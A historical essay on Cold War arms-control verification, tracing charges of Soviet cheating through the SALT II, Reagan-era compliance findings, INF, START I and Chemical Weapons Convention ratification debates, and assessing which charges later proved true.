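Much of the case against SALT II would have held even if the Soviets had fully complied. Garn objected most to the SS-18, a very large Soviet missile that could carry ten warheads. In March 1977 Carter had proposed a limit of 150, but the treaty allowed all 308 that the Soviets wanted, which together could carry 3,080 warheads. The United States had no comparable missile, and the treaty barred it from building one.

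Garn also thought the 600-kilometre limit on cruise missiles unfair, although it applied to both sides. He said such missiles, launched from the sea, could reach half the American population but only 2 to 5% of the Soviet Union. He seems to have been comparing a share of population with a share of land, which exaggerates the difference, but geography did favour the Soviets here.

During the July hearings, Garn said in a televised debate that the treaty legalized a new arms race, according to The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979). Among liberal Democrats, Edmund Muskie worried that the treaty let both sides keep building, and George McGovern wondered which new weapons the administration would offer to win votes for it. None of these complaints involved Soviet cheating. Christman answered the charge of inequality by saying that the treaty left the United States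 free to build the weapons it needed, including a new mobile missile, so American budgets would be to blame for a weak American force.

Henry Jackson had done more than any other senator to publicize the SALT I charges in 1975. Cranston said that with Jackson's support "there would be no contest". But Jackson's differences with the Carter administration over SALT II were mainly about terms. Stephen Croker, an Air Force colonel, wrote in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a 1979–80 study for a State Department seminar, that Jackson's positions on cruise missiles, the Backfire and warhead limits conflicted with the treaty. Croker added that Jackson was angry about an October 1977 newspaper article that disclosed secrets his committee had never received.

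Opponents thought it unfair to leave the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could reach the United States, out of the treaty's totals, and a House panel added that American monitors would be unable to detect significant improvements to it. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who favoured the treaty, wondered whether the Soviets building 31 or 32 in a year instead of 30 would be reason enough to abandon it. Croker found that the Backfire was far from the most important strategic issue. Senators used it because voters could understand it and it gave them an easy way to explain a vote against the treaty.

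### Glenn, Toon and the secret briefings

John Glenn was the clearest case of a senator who held back only because of verification. A former astronaut and military pilot who sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, he fundamentally supported SALT. In the spring of 1979 he told Carter that his main worry was the loss of the Iranian bases, and he said he would oppose the treaty unless he was convinced that the United States could verify it. *Time* wrote that his opposition might sway several undecided senators.

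Glenn wanted to know what the United States would be able to see, and he was not accusing the Soviets of anything. New listening posts, or convincing evidence that other systems could do the same job, might have satisfied him. Garn also offered to help the administration replace what it had lost, but he had already said that the treaty had enough other flaws to defeat it.

According to Time, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown responded to worries like Glenn's by saying he was confident that the United States would detect any significant violation. Carter and George Seignious, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said much the same. This was the "adequate" standard again. A Soviet missile that grew by 6% would have broken the 5% rule, but under this standard American monitors did not have to detect the change unless it affected the military balance.

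This may explain why two sides that had seen some of the same intelligence contradicted each other. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), by Jeffrey Barlow, paired quotations for and against the treaty. In one pair, the strategist Edward Luttwak reported that CIA director Stansfield Turner had told Congress that the United States could not yet verify the treaty reliably and would need five years to acquire the means. Turner could have been right about the treaty's individual limits while Brown was right about violations large enough to matter. Luttwak accepted that the United States could still count uncamouflaged silos. The five-year estimate matches Garn's date of 1984, but the two are not necessarily independent evidence, since Luttwak and Garn may both have been relying on Turner.

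Malcolm Toon, the US ambassador in Moscow, at first shared Glenn's doubts. He favoured the treaty but refused to endorse it in Vienna, because he could not be sure from Moscow how the loss of the Iranian stations had affected verification. After attending the secret briefings in Washington, he testified on 25 July, with Glenn among the senators present, that he now believed no militarily significant violation could escape detection and that he would speak for the treaty around the country. His statement appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979).

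Toon was a useful witness because he had been publicly sceptical and said he did not trust the Soviets. But he served the administration that was asking for his support, and he could not tell the public what had changed his mind. Garn also had access to secret briefings and came to the opposite conclusion.

### The committees

Three Senate committees held hearings on the treaty, as Carter recalled in a message to Congress (American Presidency Project). The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favourably in November 1979, by a vote usually given as 9 to 6.

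The committee sorted its proposed conditions by how much they would require of Moscow. The mildest concerned only the United States, others had to be formally communicated to the Soviets, and the strictest would have kept the treaty from taking effect until the Soviets explicitly agreed. According to Croker, the committee put a reservation that Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire was legally binding in the strictest group. It did so partly because the Soviets had ignored the unilateral American statement on heavy missiles under SALT I. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had also already said in Vienna that unilateral American interpretations would not bind Moscow on the Backfire. The committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a heavy bomber, which the Soviets would almost certainly have refused.

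The Armed Services Committee had no formal jurisdiction over the treaty, but its members knew that their opinion would carry weight. They voted ten to none, with seven members voting "present", to publish a report that in effect judged the treaty. The seven objected to the idea of a report, so their votes do not show how they felt about SALT II. A strongly critical draft circulated in the Senate. It called the Soviet assurance about the Backfire bomber false, because the plane already had the range that Moscow was promising not to give it. When Jackson and John Tower, a Texas Republican, presented the report as the committee's view, the seven protested.

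Two senators in the middle saw the treaty very differently. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose vote Croker thought might be crucial, was more or less neutral on SALT and wanted Carter to commit to raising defence spending by about 5% a year for five years. Levin would have liked a promise on the Backfire bomber that was easier to defend to his voters, but would have supported the treaty without one.

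Carter's staff also had to counter a letter, signed by 19 senators, that summarized serious concerns about the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian. Carter sent identical letters to a group of senators who had raised questions of strategy and arms control, offering to begin meetings early and saying he wanted a bipartisan consensus. Byrd supported the treaty even though letters and petitions against it were pouring in from West Virginia, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

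### Cuba and Afghanistan

In September 1979 Americans learned that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. No SALT limit covered those troops, but the historian Matthew Oyos writes that the news damaged the treaty for a time. Critics had argued all along that the Senate should judge the treaty together with Soviet behaviour elsewhere, and Garn had promised to raise the entire strategic balance when the treaty reached the floor.

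Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December. On 3 January 1980 the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked Byrd to delay Senate floor consideration of SALT II. It said ratification was still in the national interest but the invasion had made debate "inappropriate at this time". Byrd agreed. In the *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter said he would keep ratification under review as circumstances changed.

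The full Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter had hoped senators would debate it on the floor early in 1980 and vote in early spring, but arms control specialists Daniel Southerland interviewed for *Delay on SALT* thought ratification that year unlikely, "if at all".

### How much the cheating charge explains

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which had nothing to do with compliance with SALT, stopped the treaty from coming to a vote. It is less clear whether the treaty would have passed otherwise. Oyos thinks ratification was too close to call by the time of the invasion. Croker wrote that after the committee reported in November, Carter had the treaty moved to the bottom of the Senate's calendar because he lacked the votes, not because of Cuba or Afghanistan. Croker was writing within months of these events and had talked to committee members and staff, but he gave no count of likely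 votes. The White House also had an obvious reason to blame Moscow rather than admit that it was losing.

Verification was one of several problems for the treaty, and probably not the largest. Barlow's paper divided the debate into 15 pairs of arguments, only one of which was about verification. Christman, who wanted the treaty ratified, said the two main criticisms were that it was too modest and that it was unequal. Nunn wanted more defence spending, Jackson wanted different terms, and the senators Croker studied were most concerned about a bomber. Carter was also a weak advocate by then. His approval rating had fallen below 40% in 1978, and by mid-1979 people were again questioning his competence.

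Doubts about verification could still have defeated the treaty, even though most of its opponents had other reasons. The strongest evidence for this is Glenn's position and Byrd's prediction in May that verification would be one of the two debates that decided the vote. Garn also believed that the treaty might pass or fail on it. By Cranston's count, four undecided senators could have blocked the treaty, so Glenn and three others who shared his doubts would have been enough if all the other votes had fallen as Cranston expected.

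Glenn's concern was the loss of the Iranian stations, and he might have held back even if nobody had accused the Soviets of violating SALT I. Opponents like Garn and Jackson would have argued against the treaty anyway, and the past allegations of Soviet cheating added to their case. The allegations probably made the treaty harder to defend, but there is no good evidence that they decided the outcome.

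### Keeping to an unratified treaty

Carter said that the United States would abide by SALT II even though the Senate had not approved it. Croker called this the functional equivalent of an executive agreement. Humphrey called it irresponsible because, he wrote, the Soviets had twice publicly declined to be bound by the limits the United States would be accepting. Carter wavered on 14 March 1980, when he told reporters that after consulting Congress he might declare the treaty no longer in the national interest.

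Humphrey was already accusing the Soviets of violating SALT II. According to reports in the aerospace press, in January 1980 they had tested a new submarine missile, known as the Typhoon, with more than 70% of its telemetry in code. Humphrey considered this a direct violation. But the treaty restricted encryption only where it impeded verification, and the percentage did not show whether the readable portion included what American analysts needed to measure the missile. Humphrey also cited reports that the Soviets had draped a tarpaulin over part of a huge new submarine, perhaps to hide its missile launchers, but said only that this "arguably" violated the treaty.

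Ronald Reagan, who had called for a tougher policy towards Moscow, defeated Carter that November. He kept to the SALT II limits until 1986, while his officials turned complaints like Humphrey's into formal findings.

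## Reagan's findings of Soviet violations and the end of the SALT II limits, 1981 to 1989

Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 against SALT II as "fatally flawed" and said the United States should not abide by it before ratification, but as president he abided by it for nearly six years. Three Republican senators later claimed, in *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*, that he had tried to withdraw the treaty in May 1981 but that the State Department had worked to preserve Carter's policy of keeping to the limits.

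### A promise in place of a treaty

A government that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. In 1981 the Reagan administration made clear that the United States would not join SALT II, so the treaty's limits no longer legally bound the country. Both governments kept observing the limits as a political promise. On 31 May 1982 Reagan said that the United States would "refrain from actions that undercut" existing arms agreements so long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. According to the Atomic Archive, the Soviet Union again agreed to abide by the treaty.

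Reagan had to scrap old weapons to stay within the SALT II limits as new ones entered service. In June 1985, he had the navy dismantle the USS *Sam Rayburn*, an ageing missile submarine. But nobody had defined "equal restraint", and the president alone judged whether Moscow was showing it. If he decided that the Soviets were cheating, he could end the policy without a Senate vote.

### The senators' letter of June 1982

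On 9 June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a joint resolution that would have written the policy into law, and the administration lobbied for it. On 27 June four senators who usually supported Reagan asked him to withdraw his backing. They were Jesse Helms, John East, Robert Kasten and Steven Symms (St. John, 1982, *4 Senators Challenge President on SALT II*). Their letter is in a White House file at the Reagan Library, *Nuclear Freeze (11 of 16)*.

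Their main objection was constitutional. They called the resolution "de facto ratification" because it needed only a simple majority in each house. Opponents of SALT II would lose the blocking minority that had helped them in 1979. The four also argued that if American law held the United States to SALT II indefinitely, the Soviets would have no reason to hurry in START, the new talks on reducing long-range weapons.

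Their evidence of cheating was weaker. They wrote that the Soviets had repeatedly said in their own press that they would not comply, although Brezhnev had promised in 1980 to observe the treaty if the Americans did. They cited a Defense Department document as evidence that Moscow had misreported the range of one air-launched missile and the number of bombers carrying long-range missiles. They also complained about Soviet pressure on Poland and arms shipments to Cuba, neither of which the SALT limits covered. They tied these to the treaty through its preamble, which referred to a 1972 statement of principles for US-Soviet relations, but that reasoning would have made almost any hostile Soviet act a violation of an arms treaty.

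St. John reported a more specific charge from Raymond McCrory, the CIA specialist who had testified on SALT I compliance in 1979. McCrory now said the Soviets had put 180 to 200 SS-16 mobile missiles, which SALT II banned, into service at the Plesetsk test range. The CIA had reportedly counted 80 to 90.

### Findings in writing

Reagan kept his policy, but Congress used a 1984 budget law for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to require him to report in writing on Soviet compliance. He sent the first report on 23 January 1984. The Reagan Library (1984) reproduces its public summary, which covers seven issues.

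Officials wrote without qualification that the Soviets had violated the ban on biological weapons, SALT II's rule on telemetry and a promise to give proper notice of large military exercises. They wrote that a new radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty. They rated the SS-16s and a new missile, the SS-25, as "probable" violations, and some underground nuclear tests as a "likely" violation of a 150-kiloton limit. They admitted that the evidence in these last three cases was ambiguous, but they found against Moscow on all seven issues.

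Moscow had already used its SALT II allowance of one new ICBM on the SS-24, and it maintained that the SS-25 was only a modernized version of an older missile, the SS-13. The Americans replied that the SS-25 would then break a different rule, which required the warhead on an existing type of single-warhead missile to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that there was no room to add more warheads quickly. In the one test for which the Americans had data, the SS-25's warhead made up less than half.

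One test was weak evidence, but the American interpretation has held up fairly well. Moscow later declared throw-weights of about 1,000 kilograms for the SS-25 and 600 for the SS-13, a difference far greater than the 5% SALT II allowed.

Congress also asked for an older study of Soviet conduct since 1958, written by the General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers. According to TIME's *A report on arms infractions*, Reagan held this "hawkish" study for ten months while he took a softer tone towards Moscow during the election campaign. He then sent it to Congress in October 1984 without formally endorsing it.

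The administration issued further reports in 1985 and 1987, in stronger language. In June 1985 Reagan called the SS-25 a "clear and irreversible violation", less than 18 months after his officials had judged the violation only probable. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that by December 1985 he was accusing the Soviets of violations in nine cases and saying that they had made military gains by cheating.

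Two years later Reagan objected to a radar that the Soviets had moved away from a permitted site, although his officials conceded that it was not working there. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), he wrote that no treaty violation could be "considered to be a minor matter". An idle radar would hardly have mattered under the 1970s standard of adequate verification.

### The 131st bomber

Most members of Congress wanted to keep the limits. In April 1986, 52 senators, 14 of them Republicans, urged Reagan to dismantle two more submarines if necessary to stay within them. The Los Angeles Times' *52 Senators Urge Reagan to Stay in Compliance With SALT II* (1986) noted that a similar letter had helped persuade him to comply the year before. More than half the House made the same request.

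On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base American forces on the SALT limits. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986) he cited the SS-25 missile, encrypted telemetry and the Krasnoyarsk radar as Soviet violations. He was retiring two missile submarines anyway, because overhauling them would have cost too much. Their retirement kept the United States within the limits until late in the year, when the air force would fit a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles.

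The allies objected at a NATO meeting in Halifax, Canada, later that week. Lord Carrington, the alliance's secretary general, said that some governments "felt a flawed treaty was better than no treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., NATO Agree to Disagree on SALT II*). On 19 June the House voted 256 to 145 for a nonbinding resolution saying the president should keep to SALT's numerical limits as long as the Soviets did (Voteview (1986)).

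The House also passed a binding version that cut off money for weapons above the SALT II ceilings. It gave this up on 10 October, the day before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Iceland. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats Give In to Reagan on Arms Control*, Democrats feared Reagan would blame them for undermining the talks. In 1987 the Senate accepted a binding provision too, but Congress dropped it in a compromise that held American long-range weapons at existing levels.

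A B-52 bomber that landed at Carswell Air Force Base in Texas on 28 November 1986 put the United States over the SALT II ceiling of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and bombers armed with cruise missiles. Sam Nunn, who had been neutral on the treaty in 1979, said the move would help the Soviets, who could build more missiles quickly. Britain, West Germany, Canada and the Netherlands deplored it. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* noted that the administration had not accused Moscow of deploying more weapons than the treaty allowed. An aide to Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, said the Soviets had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the limits, while the United States had dismantled 48.

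The charges influenced the decision. Before the May announcement, a White House aide wrote that Soviet violations were continuing "with little abatement" and that the president's patience had run out, according to the Office of the Historian. But Reagan had opposed the treaty before he took office, and much of his May statement did not depend on the charges. He complained, for instance, that the number of Soviet missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to over 9,000 since 1979, an increase the treaty allowed. Secretary of State George Shultz implied in Halifax that the United States might not return to all the limits even if the Soviets corrected their violations.

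Reagan stayed in the ABM Treaty, the subject of the best-supported charge of Soviet cheating, but abandoned the SALT II ceilings, which the Soviets were observing.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors, and because such radars take years to build, a badly placed one would be an early sign of a forbidden national missile defence. The treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space, and Moscow claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was one. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

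Soviet officials knew the charge was correct. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms specialist, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inwards. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes this note and other Kremlin papers. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for members of Congress to visit the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. Two months later five senior officials still recommended that Moscow seek American concessions in return for action on the radar.

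The United States insisted that the Soviets tear the radar down, and in August 1988 it declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until they did. On 23 October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had taken time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because Shevardnadze had been one of the five officials.

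The Americans were right that the radar was a violation, but probably wrong to suspect that it was part of a missile defence. In June 1986 CIA analysts concluded that the Soviets had built it to close a gap in their early-warning coverage, and had chosen the prohibited site to save money and be near transport. The agency kept the report secret until 2000, so it played no part in the public debate at the time.

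### Germ weapons and yellow rain

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, and in 1984 they cited a Soviet offensive programme as a violation of the convention.

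They were right, and the programme was much larger than they knew. Two senior scientists who defected, in 1989 and 1992, described it. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities and nearly 50 supposedly civilian institutes worked on biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* recounts that the Soviets were starting a massive expansion just as they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

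*Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American intelligence, attributes the underestimate mainly to the nature of the research. Scientists use much the same methods to make a vaccine as to make a weapon, so satellite photographs of a laboratory prove little.

A mistaken belief that the United States was cheating may have led the Soviet Union to expand its biological weapons programme. The United States gave up such weapons in 1969, but its intelligence agents spread false stories that it was still making them. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon partly because they believed these stories.

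The administration's 1984 finding also covered "yellow rain". Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that American scientists had found mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi, in a sample from South-East Asia. The administration concluded that the Soviets were supplying a toxin weapon to their allies.

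Scientists outside the government then examined the yellow spots and found that they were largely pollen. The grains were hollow, as if an insect had digested them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms. They saw a swarm do this in Thailand in 1984. British and US Army laboratories did not find the toxins in the samples they tested, and American investigators who went back to the refugees could not confirm many of the accounts.

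Most scientists who have studied the question now reject the toxin charge, though the US government has never formally withdrawn it. The bee droppings explain the spots but do not rule out an attack on the Hmong with some other chemical, and a few researchers still think one occurred.

In the 1980s, Meselson mistakenly considered the tainted-meat explanation for Sverdlovsk plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

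### Tests above 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither side had ratified it, but both said they would observe it. They also agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because the yield, or power, of an explosion is hard to predict exactly.

The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. The magnitude *m* that distant stations record rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y* in kilotons, but the formula depends on the rock. Seismologists have published these for Nevada and for the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan:

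- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*
- Eastern Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of a test's seismic wave, while the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits it well. By the formulas for the two sites, a 150-kiloton test would measure about magnitude 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, three times the real figure.

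American analysts knew of the difference and subtracted a correction for it, but for years the correction was too small. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude, half of what the two formulas imply, would have made a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 260 kilotons. In early 1986 the CIA adopted a larger correction, which reportedly lowered its estimates by about a fifth.

Later that year the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up a seismic station near the Soviet test site with Velikhov's help. The Soviet military agreed only if the scientists would turn off their instruments when testing resumed, so they could study how the local rock carried seismic waves but could not measure a Soviet test.

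The two governments went further in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. They set off one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, each planned at 100 to 150 kilotons, and both countries measured each explosion. American technicians lowered an electrical cable down a hole a few metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments recorded how fast it shortened. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so technicians could calculate the yield without relying on distant seismic stations.

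American seismologists could now check their formulas against a Soviet explosion whose yield they had measured on site. When they used the Kazakh calibration, their seismic estimates agreed closely with the cable measurements. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that year that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The experiment removed most of the reason for charging that the Soviets had violated the limit, though it could not rule out that an earlier test had slightly exceeded it.

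### How the charges turned out

| Charge | Finding in January 1984 | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Secret biological weapons programme | Violation | True, and much larger than Washington knew |
| Toxin weapons ("yellow rain") | Violation | Widely rejected |
| Inadequate notice of a 1981 exercise | Violation of a political promise | Little new; a dispute over how much detail Moscow owed |
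| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | The Soviets did encrypt; the breach depends on what "impedes verification" means |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | True; Moscow admitted it in 1989, but the radar was probably for early warning |
| SS-25 as a second new missile | Probable violation | Probably true, on Moscow's later figures |
| SS-16s in service at Plesetsk | Probable violation | Probably true; Russian accounts describe a few dozen, fewer than the American estimates |
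| Tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Probably false; analysts had overestimated the yields |

The confidence officials expressed in a charge was a poor guide to whether it was true. They made their strongest charge, about the Soviet germ weapons programme, and their weakest, about yellow rain, in the same sentence and with the same confidence. They were less sure of their charges about the SS-16 and SS-25 missiles, which were probably right.

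The United States accused the Soviets of conducting nuclear tests above the permitted size, though the tests were probably legal, while missing most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Its ability to verify treaties depended on what it was monitoring. Satellites could photograph a very large radar. Seismic stations could detect large tests, but analysts needed a local measurement to judge their size. Neither method could reveal what scientists were making inside a laboratory.

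In their later reports, officials stressed what a 1987 directive called a "continuing pattern" of Soviet violations (Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*). A government that breaks one treaty is more likely to break another, so senators had some reason to weigh the cases together. But the Krasnoyarsk radar had no bearing on the seismic formula, and citing a pattern made the weak cases look stronger than they were.

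Someone who learned that yellow rain was probably bee droppings might also have dismissed the rest of the biological weapons accusation and missed the Soviet program, the largest known violation of any arms agreement of the period. The United States and the Soviet Union resolved their dispute over nuclear tests by measuring explosions together, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, because talks on adding them collapsed in 2001.

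## Treaties that passed despite cheating charges, 1988 to 1997

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 to 26. Opponents of both accused Moscow of cheating and said the United States could not verify compliance. They had more evidence of cheating than SALT II's opponents had in 1979. By 1988, Reagan's officials had formally found the Soviets in violation of several agreements, and the best-known finding, on the Krasnoyarsk radar, was correct.

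### The fear of hidden SS-20s

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles. The Soviets declared 1,752 and the Americans 859. About 650 of the Soviet missiles were SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. The SS-20 was mobile, so the Soviets could in principle have hidden some.

Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition to the INF Treaty. When the committee opened its hearings in early 1988, he handed Secretary of State George Shultz a classified document that he said showed the United States had the wrong number of Soviet missiles. "The Soviets have a plan to cheat and are cheating," Time quoted him as saying. By the floor debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*, he was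 arguing that the Soviets could have hidden hundreds of SS-20s, citing differences between American intelligence agencies' estimates.

The agencies did disagree, so at least one of them was wrong. But a declared number below an estimate may mean that the estimate was too high, and Helms could not show that the gap came from concealment. No hidden SS-20 force has been found since. The missiles that turned up unexpectedly were SS-23s in Eastern Europe, and the violation that ended the treaty in 2019 involved a newer missile.

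The inspection rules addressed part of the fear of cheating. For the first three years, American inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to designated sites. An American team would live at the Votkinsk factory, where the Soviets had assembled SS-20s, and a Soviet team would live at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made the long-range SS-25, which looked much like the SS-20 from outside. The Soviets therefore agreed to open the SS-25's shelters so that American satellites could photograph their contents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*.

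None of this would have revealed a missile at an undeclared Soviet site, which was what Helms feared. On that point, the treaty's defenders relied on Paul Nitze's argument that a hidden force would decay without tests and training. It also helped that the treaty banned the missiles completely, so a photograph of even one SS-20 would prove a violation, which it would not under a ceiling of several hundred.

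A senator could also compare a treaty the Soviets broke with no treaty. If the Soviets hid 300 SS-20s, they would keep 900 warheads. Without the treaty, they could legally keep those and the roughly 1,950 on their declared missiles. Helms could have replied that the United States would have scrapped its own missiles in the meantime, leaving it with no equivalent to the hidden ones.

The Senate voted almost directly on the cheating charge. On 23 May Helms proposed delaying the treaty until the president certified that Soviet reports on the SS-20 were accurate, and the Senate set this aside by 81 to 13, according to Voteview. A proposal by Steve Symms of Idaho to delay the treaty until the Soviets complied with the 1963 nuclear test ban had already lost by 87 to 10. On the final vote, five senators opposed the treaty and two did not vote, so at least six of the 13 who had wanted the SS-20 certification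 voted for the treaty without it.

### Reagan's advantage

Reagan had accused Moscow of cheating for most of his time in office before he asked the Senate to approve the INF Treaty in 1988. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, quotes the historian Melvyn Leffler's judgement that Reagan's reputation for "ideological purity and toughness" gave him a flexibility other American politicians lacked. Public approval of Carter's Soviet policy had fallen as he sought cooperation, while approval of Reagan's rose sharply when he did the same. Reagan's record made it hard for Senator Helms, who opposed the treaty, to tell voters that the president was naive about the Soviets.

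Reagan had other advantages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the treaty "adequately verifiable", a standard his own officials had once thought too lax. By December 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Mikhail Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably. The Democrats held the Senate majority and wanted the treaty, so Reagan did not need most conservatives' votes. The Moscow summit was due to begin two days after the vote, which made delay awkward for opponents.

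In return for their support, the Democrats attached a condition that a president could not change the agreed interpretation of the treaty without the Senate's approval. The condition came out of their quarrel with Reagan over the ABM Treaty, which he had reinterpreted to allow tests of space-based missile defences, and it had nothing to do with Soviet cheating.

One Republican senator had told Time that the INF debate was "really a dress rehearsal for START", the treaty on long-range weapons, and conservatives hoped to build a record on verification to use against it. By the time the Senate voted on START I in October 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty provided for more inspections than the INF Treaty and largely prohibited the encryption of telemetry, which had caused trouble under SALT II. The Senate approved it by 93 to 6, with 98% of voting Democrats and 88% of voting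 Republicans in favour (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018, *The Ratification Premium*). Helms voted against it because he did not think it was verifiable.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Reagan administration began work on the treaty, George H. W. Bush's administration signed it in January 1993, and Clinton sent it to the Senate. An international body inspects declared sites, and a member can demand an inspection of a suspicious one. Cheating is harder to detect than with missiles, because a plant that makes pesticides can also make ingredients for nerve agents.

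The White House withdrew the Chemical Weapons Convention on the day of a planned Senate vote in September 1996 because it did not have 67 votes. Helms, who by then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, recalled this when he opened the next debate on 23 April 1997. He said the convention "is not global, it is not verifiable, and it will not work" (Congressional Record, 1997). Four former secretaries of defense had testified against it.

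Helms added that Russia was already cheating before the convention came into force. He accused it of developing a new generation of agents to get round the convention, breaking an existing chemical weapons agreement with the United States, and lying about the size of its stocks.

He was right about the new agents. A Russian chemist had publicly described the programme in 1992, and in 2018 a nerve agent from that family, known as Novichok, poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. In 2017 international inspectors had confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes under the convention, but they had not found the weapons it kept back.

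In 1997 the charge that rivals would cheat gave senators less reason to reject the Chemical Weapons Convention than it would have in a debate about missiles. The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons under its own law, as Helms acknowledged. Another senator reported the Defense Department's view that keeping them offered "scant military advantage" (Congressional Record). Rejecting the convention would not have preserved any weapons the Pentagon wanted, whereas rejecting SALT II would have left the United States free to build more missiles.

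Helms therefore needed to show that the convention would do harm. He argued that it would give Americans a false sense of security, and that Articles X and XI, on defensive assistance and trade in chemicals, would help countries such as Iran acquire chemical technology. He called those articles the key to the whole debate.

### The conditions and who changed sides

Helms had the power to delay the convention, and he used it to bargain. A White House team spent about 30 hours with a Republican task force, and Helms and Joseph Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, led another 28 hours of talks. By 17 April the two sides had agreed on 28 conditions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reproduces the results of the talks.

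Some of the Senate's conditions for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with cheating by requiring tough American action against violators and detailed reports on monitoring. Others limited costs, protected export controls or preserved the military's right to use tear gas in some situations. Helms said that without the concession on tear gas the convention "would never have come to the floor".

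Two of the conditions weakened inspection. Inspectors could not send samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories, and they would need a search warrant if an American company refused them entry. In one speech, Helms complained both that the convention could not be verified and that foreign inspectors would rifle through the files of American businesses. Both complaints are reasonable, but any change that addressed one would have made the other worse.

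The administration had to win floor votes to remove five more disputed conditions. These would have made American membership depend on, among other things, Russian compliance, the participation of states like Iraq and North Korea, and certification that the convention could be verified. The convention's supporters called them "killer" amendments because the president could not have met them before the convention took effect on 29 April, if ever. After that date, a country that had not joined would have no seat on the new organization's governing bodies and could not supply inspectors. The Jamestown Foundation's *Senate Action on Chemical Treaty Puts Pressure on Russian Duma* reported that the Senate rejected all five.

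The day before the Senate vote, the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) suggested that momentum had shifted against the convention. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it. It would have failed if eight of those senators had voted against it.

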